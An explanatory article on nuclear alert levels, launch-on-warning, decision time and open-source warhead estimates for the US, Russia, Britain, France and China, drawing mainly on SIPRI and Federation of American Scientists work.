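# Nuclear alert status, launch readiness and the effect of AI on crisis decision time

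## What alert status means and how a nuclear launch is decided

Nuclear alert status is how ready a state keeps its nuclear weapons in peacetime. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Some keep warheads on missiles that a crew could fire within minutes of an order. Others store most of their warheads apart from the missiles and would need longer to use them.

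The difference matters most when sensors report incoming missiles and a leader must decide whether to fire back before they land. The report may be wrong, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. The number of minutes the leader has therefore affects the risk of a nuclear war that nobody intended, and artificial intelligence (AI) might change that number. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that AI already contributes to many nuclear command and control systems. These systems are the people, procedures and communications through which a leader orders the use of nuclear weapons or holds them back. They add that AI is usually assumed to do mostly supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators.

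### Three questions about readiness

The phrase "on alert" covers three separate questions: whether the warheads are on missiles, whether a crew could fire those missiles within minutes, and whether the state plans to fire them on warning of an attack.

The simplest element of alert status is where the warheads are. A mated warhead is fitted to its missile. A de-mated warhead is stored separately, either on the same base or in a distant depot. "Deployed" covers both warheads on missiles and those held at a base with operational forces, so a bomb in a vault at a bomber base counts as deployed. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 4,000 warheads were deployed worldwide in January 2026, and that only a little over half of those were on high alert, meaning mounted on missiles that crews can fire within minutes of an order.

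A warhead can be mounted on a missile and still be days from being ready to fire. Britain keeps at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea at all times, but the UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), written for the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that submarines on patrol are at "several days' notice to fire". The government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* uses the same words. American submarines can launch in minutes, according to SIPRI's 2024 yearbook.

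Outsiders cannot really tell how firm Britain's official notice period is. SIPRI also noted that loading target coordinates into the missiles would take only moments, and Kristensen and Korda count some British warheads among those on high alert despite the official statement. Both points would fit that statement if the delay comes from orders and procedures rather than hardware, but the official wording does not explain what the days are for. It may also be going out of date, because the UK government's newer guide, *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (August 2026), gives no notice period and describes the country's nuclear posture as under constant review.

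A state may be able to fire within minutes without planning to fire on warning. The missiles on American submarines, for example, might well survive an attack on US territory, so a president could hold back the response, as the Congressional Research Service (the research body of the US Congress) points out. China is building the means to fire on warning, although Kristensen and Korda think that the vast majority of its warheads are in storage, away from their launchers. It is developing early warning (the satellites, radars and staff that detect missile launches and judge whether they are an attack) and, in their account, a missile posture similar to the Russian and American one, to make its forces less vulnerable to a large first strike.

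### From detection to firing

Most public information about launch procedure concerns the United States. The fullest recent account is *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists that draws on interviews with former officials. The launch sequence has six steps: detection, assessment, briefing, decision, authenticated order and firing. Military planners do much of the work years in advance, when they choose targets, match weapons to them and have lawyers review the resulting strike options.

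Satellites detect a missile launch first. Their infrared sensors pick up the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs US nuclear operations, and to the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon.

Staff there then assess what the satellites have detected, along with any other intelligence, and tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. Ground radars provide a second check. They track missiles in flight by a different physical principle from the satellites, so a fault that affected one would be less likely to affect the other. But the radars detect a long-range missile only some minutes into its flight, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under pressure may decide before their data arrive. Some doubt remains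 even with both sources. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, told her that confidence in a warning can be very high but that there is almost no such thing as certainty.

General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that advisers normally try to confirm what is happening first, then more senior people join the call, and the president joins last if it still seems necessary. If the warning were of a massive surprise attack, officers would probably bring the president in immediately. The head of Strategic Command would probably lay out the strike options on this emergency conference. Some advisers might be unreachable, and the president need not listen to those who do join.

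Only the U.S. president can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the decision, although officers must refuse an illegal order. When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strikes. Planners simplified the book after President Carter complained that he could not use it quickly, and a former aide to President Clinton compared the result to a breakfast menu. The president can also wait or ask for a new option, but creating one takes time and works only for small strikes. In *New Report*, a summary from around 2012 of a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kristensen objected that time constraints would force leaders to pick from ready-made responses when they should be thinking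 the matter through.

To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card to prove the president's identity. The card does not unlock any weapon, despite the popular idea of "the nuclear codes". The command centre then sends an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, with the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. US policy requires human action at this stage. According to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, Congress wrote that principle into the defence act for 2025, and the government restated it in May 2026.

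The launch crews open a safe, compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card and, if they match, prepare the missiles. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers share control of fifty missiles. If two crews turn their keys, all fifty launch, even if the other six officers refuse. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people, including the captain.

The checks in the last two steps establish only that the order comes from the president. By then, nobody is in a position to test whether the warning was right. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director cited by the Congressional Research Service, described the whole arrangement as designed for speed, not debate. But if the president starts the conversation when no attack has been detected, there is no deadline, and officers at the command centre have time to ask why the president wants to use nuclear weapons and to bring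 in advisers.

### Launch on warning, riding out an attack and decision time

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands. US officials usually call it "launch under attack". The argument for it is that an attacker knows where fixed silos are and could destroy the missiles in them before they are launched. Many missiles now carry several warheads that can strike separate targets, so one incoming missile could destroy the missiles in several silos, or as many as ten in an example from Kristensen and Korda. A leader who waits may lose the silo force and perhaps the command system needed to give any order. For decades, Russia and the United States have given this as their reason for high alert.

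Riding out an attack means waiting until warheads have exploded before deciding whether to retaliate. This removes the danger of retaliating for an attack that never happened, but it requires that enough weapons and some means of commanding them survive. That is why the United States has submarines at sea, bombers that can leave their bases early in a crisis, and aircraft equipped to take over from destroyed command centres.

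Decision time is the interval between a leader being told of an attack and the last moment at which a launch order could still take effect before impact. It is what remains after subtraction:

$$D = F - W - L$$

Here *F* is the flight time of the attacking missiles, *W* is the time from their launch until the leader hears of it, and *L* is the time needed to authenticate the order, send it and fire. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than ten minutes for *D* in an attack on the United States from Russian territory, where *F* is around thirty minutes. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast would leave less time. An extra check may make the warning more trustworthy, but it lengthens *W* and so shortens *D*. A quicker assessment that is no less accurate gives the leader more time.

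The limit applies only to a leader who wants to fire before impact, and analysts disagree about how much that matters. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, argue that American policy is built to push a president towards launching under attack. They say that with vulnerable silo missiles and a few minutes to decide, being formally free to wait makes little difference. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the option to launch promptly answer that a president can always wait, that nobody would be likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. The disagreement is largely about whether a president with advisers on the line and a countdown running would really wait. Ronald Reagan doubted that anyone could reason in the six minutes he expected to have. The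 Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) describes a new nuclear strategy review that the Pentagon is conducting, which may change the written policy.

### Accidental, unauthorised and inadvertent use

A nuclear weapon could go off in three ways without anyone having wanted a nuclear war. In accidental use, a technical fault or a slip launches or detonates a weapon that nobody had decided to use. In unauthorised use, someone without the authority to fire, such as a rogue commander, does so deliberately. In inadvertent use, the legitimate leader gives the order with valid codes, but does so because of an error, a misreading or the pressure of events, as when a president launches on a false warning.

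Not all writers use these terms this way. The Congressional Research Service refers to the "accidental or inadvertent" start of a war when it discusses false warnings. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes past US reforms as attempts to prevent launches by rogue commanders or through mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers. Code locks and the rule that several people must act together serve that purpose. So did withdrawing authority from military commanders. Until 1992, the head of the US-Canadian warning command could have used low-yield nuclear weapons to defend the two countries, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. In peacetime, land-based US missiles are also aimed at the open ocean, which would limit the harm from an accidental launch.

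None of this does much to prevent inadvertent use, in which the leader who orders the launch is mistaken. Better information or more time could help. The mistake can happen even when every sensor works correctly. Five states have dual-capable missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a state under attack may be unable to tell which kind is coming. One side in a conventional war might also bomb launchers without realizing that they have a nuclear role. Kristensen and Korda see a risk of inadvertent escalation in both cases, meaning a move to a higher level of war that neither side intended.

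### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can directly measure the risk of a nuclear war starting by mistake. None has, so there is no rate to calculate, and governments keep the details of alert and command secret. The secrecy is growing. Britain stopped publishing figures for its deployed warheads and missiles in 2021, and the expiry of the New START treaty in February 2026 ended the official declarations that outsiders used to check their estimates of US and Russian forces. Researchers therefore rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. They estimate forces from satellite images and budgets, reconstruct timelines from physics and officials' recollections, and study known false alarms. They also build probability models, but the results depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to test against a real case. In experiments, they put volunteers or language models (AI systems trained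 on text that answer in text) through a simulated crisis, without the stakes of a real one.

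## Force estimates: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France

Almost every public estimate of how many warheads are on alert comes from one small team. Hans Kristensen, Matt Korda and their colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, write the Nuclear Notebook, a long-running series of country estimates in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Kristensen and Korda also write the SIPRI chapter, and Kristensen is a main contributor to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), which gives the same total for deployed warheads as SIPRI. These three publications share one count, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

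### How analysts infer readiness

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) base their estimates on open sources: government releases (budgets, statements, declassified documents and treaty data), reports from the press, industry and think tanks, and commercial satellite images. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, they say they check each figure against several of these sources and, where possible, against private conversations with officials.

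Satellite images show which launchers exist and whether they are under construction, so outsiders can use them to test official claims. In December 2025 the commander of Russia's missile forces announced that the last new missile was in its silo at a base in the Kaluga region. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that images from March 2026 showed two silos there where construction had not begun. Ordinary photographs also let analysts identify each American B-52 bomber as nuclear-capable or conventional-only, because small external fins distinguish the two versions.

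The number and length of patrols give a rough idea of how many submarines are at sea. American submarines make 30 to 36 deterrent patrols a year, lasting 77 days on average, so about six to eight are on patrol on a typical day. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that eight to ten are at sea. The difference may exist only because a submarine can be at sea without being on patrol, but it suggests that such estimates are imprecise by a couple of submarines.

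None of this shows directly whether a crew could fire within minutes. A closed silo usually looks the same from orbit whether or not the missile inside is ready. Analysts can count the missiles, but to estimate how many are ready, they rely on what governments and officers have said about normal practice.

The team's warhead estimates have been good where anyone could check them. In 2024 the US government disclosed that its stockpile had held 3,748 warheads in September 2023, and the Notebook had estimated 3,708. That comparison tested the estimate of the stockpile's size, but not of how much of it was ready to fire. The team says it is less confident in its estimates for Russia than in those for the United States, Britain and France, but more confident than in those for the other five nuclear-armed states. Kristensen and colleagues also warn that governments and researchers sometimes cite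 each other's estimates in a circle without the reader knowing, and that many of the figures for Russian weapons come originally from the US military, which tends to favour the worst case.

### What went with New START

New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (those for long-range missiles and bombers). Each side declared its totals twice a year. By the time Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The totals were the useful part for outside analysts, who could combine them with counts of each missile type to estimate how many warheads each type carried.

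Public data under New START stopped well before the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia last reported 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, for September 2022, and the United States last reported 1,419 warheads on 662, for March 2023. By January 2025 the US State Department could no longer determine whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limit in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

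The limit itself expired in 2026, along with the legal basis for restarting the exchanges. While the limit applied, analysts had some reason to assume that Russia's deployed total stayed near 1,550. They now have only Russia's word that it will stay within the old limit for the time being. The US government rejected a Russian offer that both sides stay within it.

Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the United States and Russia could field hundreds of additional weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Kristensen and colleagues put the possible Russian increase at up to 60 per cent and estimate the time needed for each type of weapon. Crews could arm the bombers in hours or days, but fully loading the submarines could take months, and changing the load on every land-based missile could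 take several years. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes a similar problem for the American land-based force, which could go from 400 warheads to 800 at most, and doing so would take considerable labour and time. These estimates are compatible if the first few hundred weapons went onto bombers and some of the submarines.

The speed matters for alert status because the extra warheads could go onto missiles already on high alert, increasing the number of warheads ready to fire without readying any more missiles.

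### The totals for January 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and waiting for dismantlement. They count 4,012 as deployed and 2,100 to 2,200 as on high alert. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives the same world total and stockpile, but lists 3,912 warheads as deployed and approximately 2,100 as on high alert. The Federation of American Scientists has since updated that web page with 2026 figures.

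| Estimated warheads, early 2026 | Deployed, strategic | Deployed, non-strategic | In reserve | Military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 0 | 2,604 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,670 | 100 | 1,930 | 3,700 |
| France | 280 | – | 10 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | – | 105 | 225 |
| All nine states | 3,912 | 100 | 5,733 | 9,745 |

*Source: Kristensen and colleagues. The bottom row includes the five states that the table leaves out.*

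The difference of 100 in the deployed figures looks like a matter of definition. The Federation's 3,912 counts only strategic warheads, and it lists about 100 American bombs at air bases in Europe separately. Adding the two gives SIPRI's 4,012. The high-alert figures hardly differ, since 2,100 is the bottom of SIPRI's range.

Changes in these estimates don't always reflect changes in the forces themselves. SIPRI's deployed total rose by about 100 during 2025, but part of that increase came from a reassessment of Russian forces. Around 2012, Kristensen estimated that about 1,800 American and Russian warheads were ready within minutes. Today's estimate is higher, but it includes British and French warheads, and the team has revised its assumptions since then. Still, the figures give no clear sign that alert levels have fallen.

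### The United States

The American force is the easiest one for which to build up an alert count. The Air Force has 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos in five states, with one warhead on each. It keeps another 50 silos empty but able to take a missile. The Navy has 14 missile submarines, of which eight to ten are usually at sea. Kristensen and colleagues think that four or five of those are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas and that another four or five could come to full alert in hours or days. A submarine has up to 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, or about 90 warheads per boat. Missiles ready times warheads on each then gives

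$$400 \times 1 + (4\ \text{to}\ 5) \times 90 = 760\ \text{to}\ 850$$

The land-based estimate is fairly reliable, since the number of silos is public and every missile has a single warhead. It assumes that all 400 missiles are ready at once, which is slightly too high if any are down for maintenance. The submarine estimate is less certain because it relies on outsiders' judgement of how many boats are on hard alert, and one boat more or less changes the total by 90 warheads. The figure of 90 is an average, because the missiles on a boat carry different numbers of warheads to give planners more choice of targets.

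This count is also for an ordinary day. If the second group of submarines came to full alert, the total would be between 1,120 and 1,300, so the United States could, within hours or days, have about 50 percent more warheads ready to fire. This matters when comparing alert levels between countries, or between peacetime and a crisis.

The number of land-based missiles on alert may fall as the missiles age. Their replacement, Sentinel, is at least four years late, and a 2020 Air Force briefing indicated that a three-year delay could take about 85 missiles off alert. The Air Force has cut back test launches to save parts. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon might also put more warheads on the remaining missiles, in which case the number of warheads on alert would not necessarily fall.

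Bombers are deployed but not on high alert. About 60 American bombers have nuclear missions, but they don't normally carry nuclear weapons, so crews would have to take the weapons out of storage and load them before the aircraft could fly armed. About 300 of these weapons are at two bomber bases, Minot in North Dakota and Whiteman in Missouri. Kristensen and colleagues count them as deployed because crews could load them quickly. About 505 more are in a central store in New Mexico. A third bomber base, Barksdale in Louisiana, currently has no nuclear storage, so its aircraft would presumably have to collect weapons elsewhere or wait for a delivery.

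The 100 bombs in Europe are less ready for use. Using them requires authorisation from the US president and, according to NATO, political approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group. Turkey does not let the United States permanently base aircraft alongside the bombs stored there, so American planes would first have to fly in.

The United States says its president has the option to launch under attack, before incoming weapons hit, but does not have to. As a candidate, Barack Obama promised to work with Russia on taking weapons off what he called "hair-trigger" alert. Kristensen recounts that the Obama administration's 2010 policy review kept the existing posture, and Kristensen and colleagues describe the 2018 and 2022 reviews as broadly consistent with it.

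### Russia

Russia's land-based force has about 324 nuclear-armed missiles, roughly 200 of them on road-mobile launchers and the rest in silos. These missiles carry an estimated 892 deployed warheads, and submarines carry another 704. Kristensen and colleagues write that the strategic missiles in silos and on submarines "remain on alert with nuclear warheads and ready to launch within minutes".

If the world total is right, that sentence cannot mean every deployed missile warhead. All 1,596 of Russia's and the 760 to 850 American ones would total more than 2,350, which is above SIPRI's 2,100 to 2,200 even before adding Britain and France. Subtracting the American range from SIPRI's leaves 1,250 to 1,440 for the other three countries together. So the team must be treating some Russian missiles as not ready, most likely those on submarines in port and perhaps some of the mobile launchers, which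 the sentence about readiness does not mention. Russia's share of the alert total is therefore much less certain than the American share, and a Russian count built up in the same way would need a figure for submarines at sea.

The number of warheads on each missile is uncertain too. About 40 of the silo missiles are heavy Soviet-era SS-18s that can carry ten warheads each. The estimate assumes they carry five, because Russia would have needed a reduction of roughly that size to stay within New START. The submarine total of 704 warheads is based on eleven boats in service, with 16 missiles each and four warheads per missile. Seven of those boats have a newer missile that can carry six warheads, but the estimate assumes four, again because of the treaty limit. If Russia fully loaded the SS-18s and the newer submarine missiles, it would have 424 more deployed warheads on the same launchers.

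The lower loadings have some support, since they produce a total of 1,596 warheads, close to the 1,549 that Russia declared in 2022. The declared figure also counted one notional warhead for each bomber, however, and is now four years old. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the whole Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, the first such American disclosure in more than three decades. The disclosure led the team to raise its own estimate to 4,400. The US figure is consistent with the team's number for strategic warheads, but it does not show how many of them are on missiles.

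Russian bombers, like American ones, do not normally carry nuclear weapons, and arming them would take hours or days. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 200 of the bombers' weapons are at two bases, Engels in the south-west and Ukrainka in the far east. It is questionable whether all of these should still count as deployed. Russia has moved most of its bombers away from Engels since 2022 because of Ukrainian drone attacks, and recent images show only a few there at a time. In June 2025 drones destroyed seven bombers at two other bases. Weapons stored at a base cannot be loaded quickly if the aircraft are thousands of kilometres away. Russia's roughly 1,800 non-strategic warheads, for shorter-range weapons, are in storage and are not included in the alert count.

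Russia is more explicit than the United States about acting on a warning. Its published deterrence policy of 2024 lists conditions under which it could, but need not, use nuclear weapons. The first is reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies. The missiles need not be nuclear or have landed. Another is reliable data on a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons, once they cross the Russian border. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans to match the policy.

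Analysts believe that only President Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have the briefcases that can authorise a launch, and that one of the other two must co-sign an order from Putin. This is a formal check that the American system lacks, but it requires two people to be reachable in the minutes available, and it gives little indication of whether either subordinate would refuse.

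### The United Kingdom

*Armas nucleares del Reino Unido 2024* (2024), a repost of the Notebook's British edition, notes that Britain is the only nuclear-armed state with a single type of delivery system. All its warheads are for missiles on four submarines. Kristensen and colleagues count 120 of the estimated 225 warheads as deployed, enough for three submarines at 40 each. When only one submarine is at sea, about 40 warheads are on patrol, and these are probably the British part of the high-alert total.

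The figure of 40 is getting old, as it dates from when the government still published such numbers. In 2021 the government raised the ceiling on the stockpile to 260 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021) noted that this made Britain the first Western nuclear-armed state to increase its stockpile since the Cold War. SIPRI does not think the arsenal grew in 2025, but an increase would be hard to confirm without official figures.

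Britain's official "several days" notice to fire was last confirmed in 2025, so it can't safely be described as current policy without that date. The high-alert total nevertheless includes British warheads. Kristensen's older description may best reconcile the two. He described Britain and France as keeping some weapons on alert, but at lower readiness than the United States and Russia.

Britain has not committed to launching on warning or to waiting. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, describes the government as deliberately ambiguous about "when, how and at what scale" it would use nuclear weapons. But Britain has no missile silos, so the usual argument for a quick launch, that silos are vulnerable, does not apply.

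It has become harder for Britain to keep a submarine at sea. Patrols lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s but have reportedly stretched to between 150 and 200 days because of delays in refitting the old submarines and building their replacements. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the longer patrols may have contributed to operating errors, accidents and personnel problems. They also note that Britain has not successfully test-launched its missile in more than a decade, though they attribute the 2024 failure to test equipment on the missile. A count of warheads on alert does not reflect these problems or crew fatigue.

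Britain also plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that could carry American nuclear bombs from the 2030s. These would give Britain a second nuclear force that would be slower to use, because the bombs would have to be loaded and would need American authorisation.

### France

France has submarines and aircraft but no land-based missiles. Its submarine missile, the M51, can carry up to six warheads, although France has loaded fewer on some missiles to gain flexibility in choosing targets. Rafale aircraft carry a nuclear cruise missile. The Federation counts 280 of the 290 warheads in the French stockpile as deployed, a far higher share than in any other state, partly because France keeps almost nothing in reserve. The remaining ten appear to be for its one aircraft carrier, which does not normally carry them but could at short notice.

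SIPRI includes only a small number of French warheads in its high-alert total, so the deployed share of 97 per cent should not be read as the share that could be fired within minutes. The 280 deployed warheads include weapons for aircraft as well as those on submarines. Calculating the number on high alert would require knowing how many warheads are on the submarines actually on patrol, which the Federation's table does not list separately. The French figures also come with no official notice to fire comparable to Britain's. Like Britain, France has no silos to lose, which weakens the case for firing on warning.

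In early 2026, the French government announced that it would increase its number of warheads and stop publishing figures for its arsenal. Part of the growth will probably be in the air force, which plans to return nuclear weapons to a base in eastern France with two additional Rafale squadrons by 2035. More aircraft and air-launched missiles would add to the stockpile, and probably to the deployed total, but not much to the number of warheads ready within minutes.

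The end of French disclosure may matter more for tracking alert levels. Kristensen and colleagues still place France with the United States and Britain among the more transparent states, so they have more confidence in their French estimate than in their Russian one. With the arsenal growing and no new official figures, the estimate of 290 warheads will go out of date in the same way as Britain's figure of 40 warheads per submarine.

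## Force estimates: China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and what separate storage changes

China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have about 1,130 nuclear warheads in total, nearly all of them probably stored apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Kristensen and Korda list only 46 as deployed in January 2026, with 34 in China and 12 in India. A year earlier they listed 24, all Chinese. They call both new figures very uncertain. A difference of a dozen warheads affects the risk of a mistaken launch less than separate storage does, because a state that stores its warheads separately must do a good deal of work before it can fire them.

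### From storage to launch

China's procedure is the best documented of the five. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from several studies of the Chinese military. The procedure starts with a release order from the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. China keeps most of its warheads in regional stores and in a hardened central facility in the Qinling mountains.

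The warheads then have to travel by rail, road or sometimes air from the central store to six missile bases, and from there to individual brigades, according to a semi-official American military study reported on by The Washington Times (2026). Each base has its own unit for storing, managing and moving warheads.

Next, someone has to fit the warhead to the missile. Technicians may first need to install components left out of the warhead during storage. At China's three new silo fields, the missile brigade probably fits the warheads on site, while elsewhere this probably happens at the base. Crews would presumably check the assembled weapon, although little is public about how. Finally, mobile launchers disperse to their launch sites, and silo crews make their own preparations.

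These tasks belong to a sequence of six alert stages, starting with day-to-day readiness. In the second stage, missile bases speed up their launch preparations. In the third, the bases go to maximum readiness, along with their air defences and ground crews. In the fourth, designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives. The fifth stage is a preparatory order with exact timings, and the sixth is the launch order. The published outline omits the point at which crews fit the warheads.

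Few times have been published for the individual steps, so any total has to rest on comparison and rough arithmetic. Arming American and Russian bombers would take hours or days, even though some of their weapons are stored on the same base. China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, has its main headquarters for warhead storage in the city of Baoji, roughly 1,500 kilometres in a straight line from the silo field near Hami in Xinjiang. A train averaging 60 kilometres an hour would need at least a day to get there. A warhead stored next to the silo would not need that journey, and the remaining steps might take only hours.

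The effect on decision time follows from the earlier formula, in which *F* was the flight time of the attacking missiles, *W* the time until the leader hears of them and *L* the time needed to send the order and fire. For a de-mated force, the preparation time *P* also has to come off:

$$D = F - W - P - L$$

If incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and preparing a launch takes only two hours, *D* is below minus 90 minutes. Even if leaders ordered a launch immediately, no missile could leave before the first warheads landed.

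An adversary watching from space has the best chance of seeing warheads being transported and launchers dispersing, since trains, convoys and launchers move in the open. The release order is harder to detect because it is only a message, as are checks that happen under a roof. Fitting warheads to missiles is somewhere in between. In April and May 2024, satellite images showed camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, one of China's new silo fields. Kristensen and colleagues concluded that crews were probably repairing or replacing the silo lids, because the covers were too low for loading a missile and American intelligence had reported that some lids did not work properly. The images alone would not have shown what the crews were doing. Yumen and Hami each have at least one underground installation, and if China stores warheads there, their trip to the silos would be short and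 hard to spot.

### What separation prevents and what it costs

A leader whose warheads are in storage cannot start a nuclear war within minutes of a false warning. By the time the weapons are ready to fire, the attack will either have happened or not. Separation also protects against unauthorised use, because a missile crew that decided to fire on its own would have no warhead. That may matter a lot to a leader who distrusts his officers. Xi has removed several Rocket Force commanders since 2023, and Kristensen and colleagues think this makes him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

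The protection lasts only as long as the warheads stay in storage. In their view, a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension, perhaps with conventional fighting, which would give China time to mount its warheads on missiles. If so, the warheads would be in place when a leader is most likely to believe a false warning. Separate storage therefore removes much of the risk from a false alarm in calm periods, but much less during a war.

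The stores are a weakness because an attacker who destroys one can eliminate the warheads for many missiles without having to find the launchers. The Washington Times described the study of China's storage system as valuable to Pentagon planners who would have to prepare pre-emptive strikes on it, because China does not mate its warheads with missiles until ordered. The usual answer is that China has launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, so even a large nuclear power could not prevent some retaliation. That is true only if enough warheads survive in the stores or leave before the stores are hit.

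A conventional strike on a warhead store can also be dangerous. In earlier private conversations, Chinese officials said that their country could answer a conventional attack on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons.

All this gives a state with stored warheads a reason to bring them out early, and an adversary may misread the movement. In an April 2026 report to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chinese government described raising the alert level under a nuclear threat as a way to deter the enemy from using nuclear weapons. This works only if the enemy notices, but an enemy who sees warheads leaving storage cannot tell whether China is preparing to retaliate or to strike first, and might attack the storage sites before they are empty.

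Storing warheads separately moves the hard decision earlier. A president with missiles on high alert may have minutes to decide whether to fire, while a leader with stored warheads has to decide hours or days beforehand whether to bring them out, probably on vaguer evidence. Bringing them out by mistake is less dangerous than firing by mistake, because crews can return warheads to storage but nobody can recall a launched missile.

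### China

China has about 620 warheads and may be moving away from separate storage. Kristensen and Korda estimate that up to 34 of them were deployed in January 2026. They base this partly on US Defense Department reports that a few mobile battalions may carry warheads during peacetime exercises, and partly on private remarks by US officials that Chinese submarines on patrol may be armed. China has six missile submarines with 12 missiles each, and they assume one warhead per missile, so one armed submarine would account for 12 of the 34.

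Nobody has confirmed either report. The same analysts' July 2026 Notebook sounds more doubtful. It says that nearly all Chinese warheads are in storage and that Xi's purges make a handover to the military unlikely. It would be reasonable to treat 34 as the most that current evidence supports rather than as a best guess.

Since 2020, China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. These missiles are quick to launch because crews do not have to fuel them first. According to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US ‘increasingly vulnerable’*, the Pentagon judged in its December 2025 report that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. The Pentagon linked them to a posture it calls "early warning counterstrike", which is the same as launch on warning. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, noted that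 much of the report's data runs only to late 2024 or early 2025, so the number of loaded silos may have grown since.

Kristensen and Korda found no public evidence that China has put warheads on the missiles in its new silos, although they think small parts of the silo fields may take part in alert drills. The size of China's stockpile suggests that it has made warheads for these missiles, but those warheads could all be in storage. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos.

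The rest of the Pentagon's case concerns sensors and training. China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and they can reportedly alert a command centre within three to four minutes. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson 2025) highlights a December 2024 exercise in which China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The Pentagon took this as a sign that China could rapidly launch several missiles from silos. In a November 2021 exercise, officers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to fire their own missile on the spot. Chinese reports did not specify whether the battalion had a nuclear role.

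China's official statements suggest otherwise, or at least do not go as far. The government has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated the promise in a white paper in November 2025. Its April 2026 report describes a "moderate level of alert" in normal times and a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". In English, that last phrase could include missiles still in the air, which would allow launch on warning, or only warheads that have exploded, which would mean riding out the attack before responding. Chinese officials have called the Pentagon's annual reports exaggerated, but the government has neither denied building the silo fields nor said much about them.

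Kristensen and colleagues, citing work by Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, are not convinced that China has formally adopted a more aggressive posture. China may want to be able to disperse and launch quickly in a crisis without planning to fire on warning. For decades it has had missiles in silos that it would have armed in a crisis and tried to launch before an attacker destroyed them. The satellites could also serve a future missile defence system. Still, they think it reasonable to assume that China would want a posture like those of the United States and Russia, since both countries insist that theirs is necessary and stabilising.

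The evidence for early-warning counterstrike is consistent with the evidence for separate storage if China plans to launch on warning only after raising its alert level. Stored warheads take hours to prepare, which is too long for a launch on warning, so that option becomes possible only once the warheads are on the missiles and *P* is close to zero. Peacetime mating of warheads to missiles at the silo fields would therefore be the clearest sign of a permanent change. More satellites or more loaded silos would show a growing capability, but not when China meant to use it.

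Corruption makes it harder to judge how ready the force is. In July 2023 the government replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar with officers from the navy and the air force. Erickson notes that the new commander also lost his post later, and that the Pentagon thinks the scandal may have led Chinese leaders to question the force's readiness. Corruption may have caused the faulty silo lids, but the Pentagon thinks the investigation probably led the Rocket Force to repair the silos.

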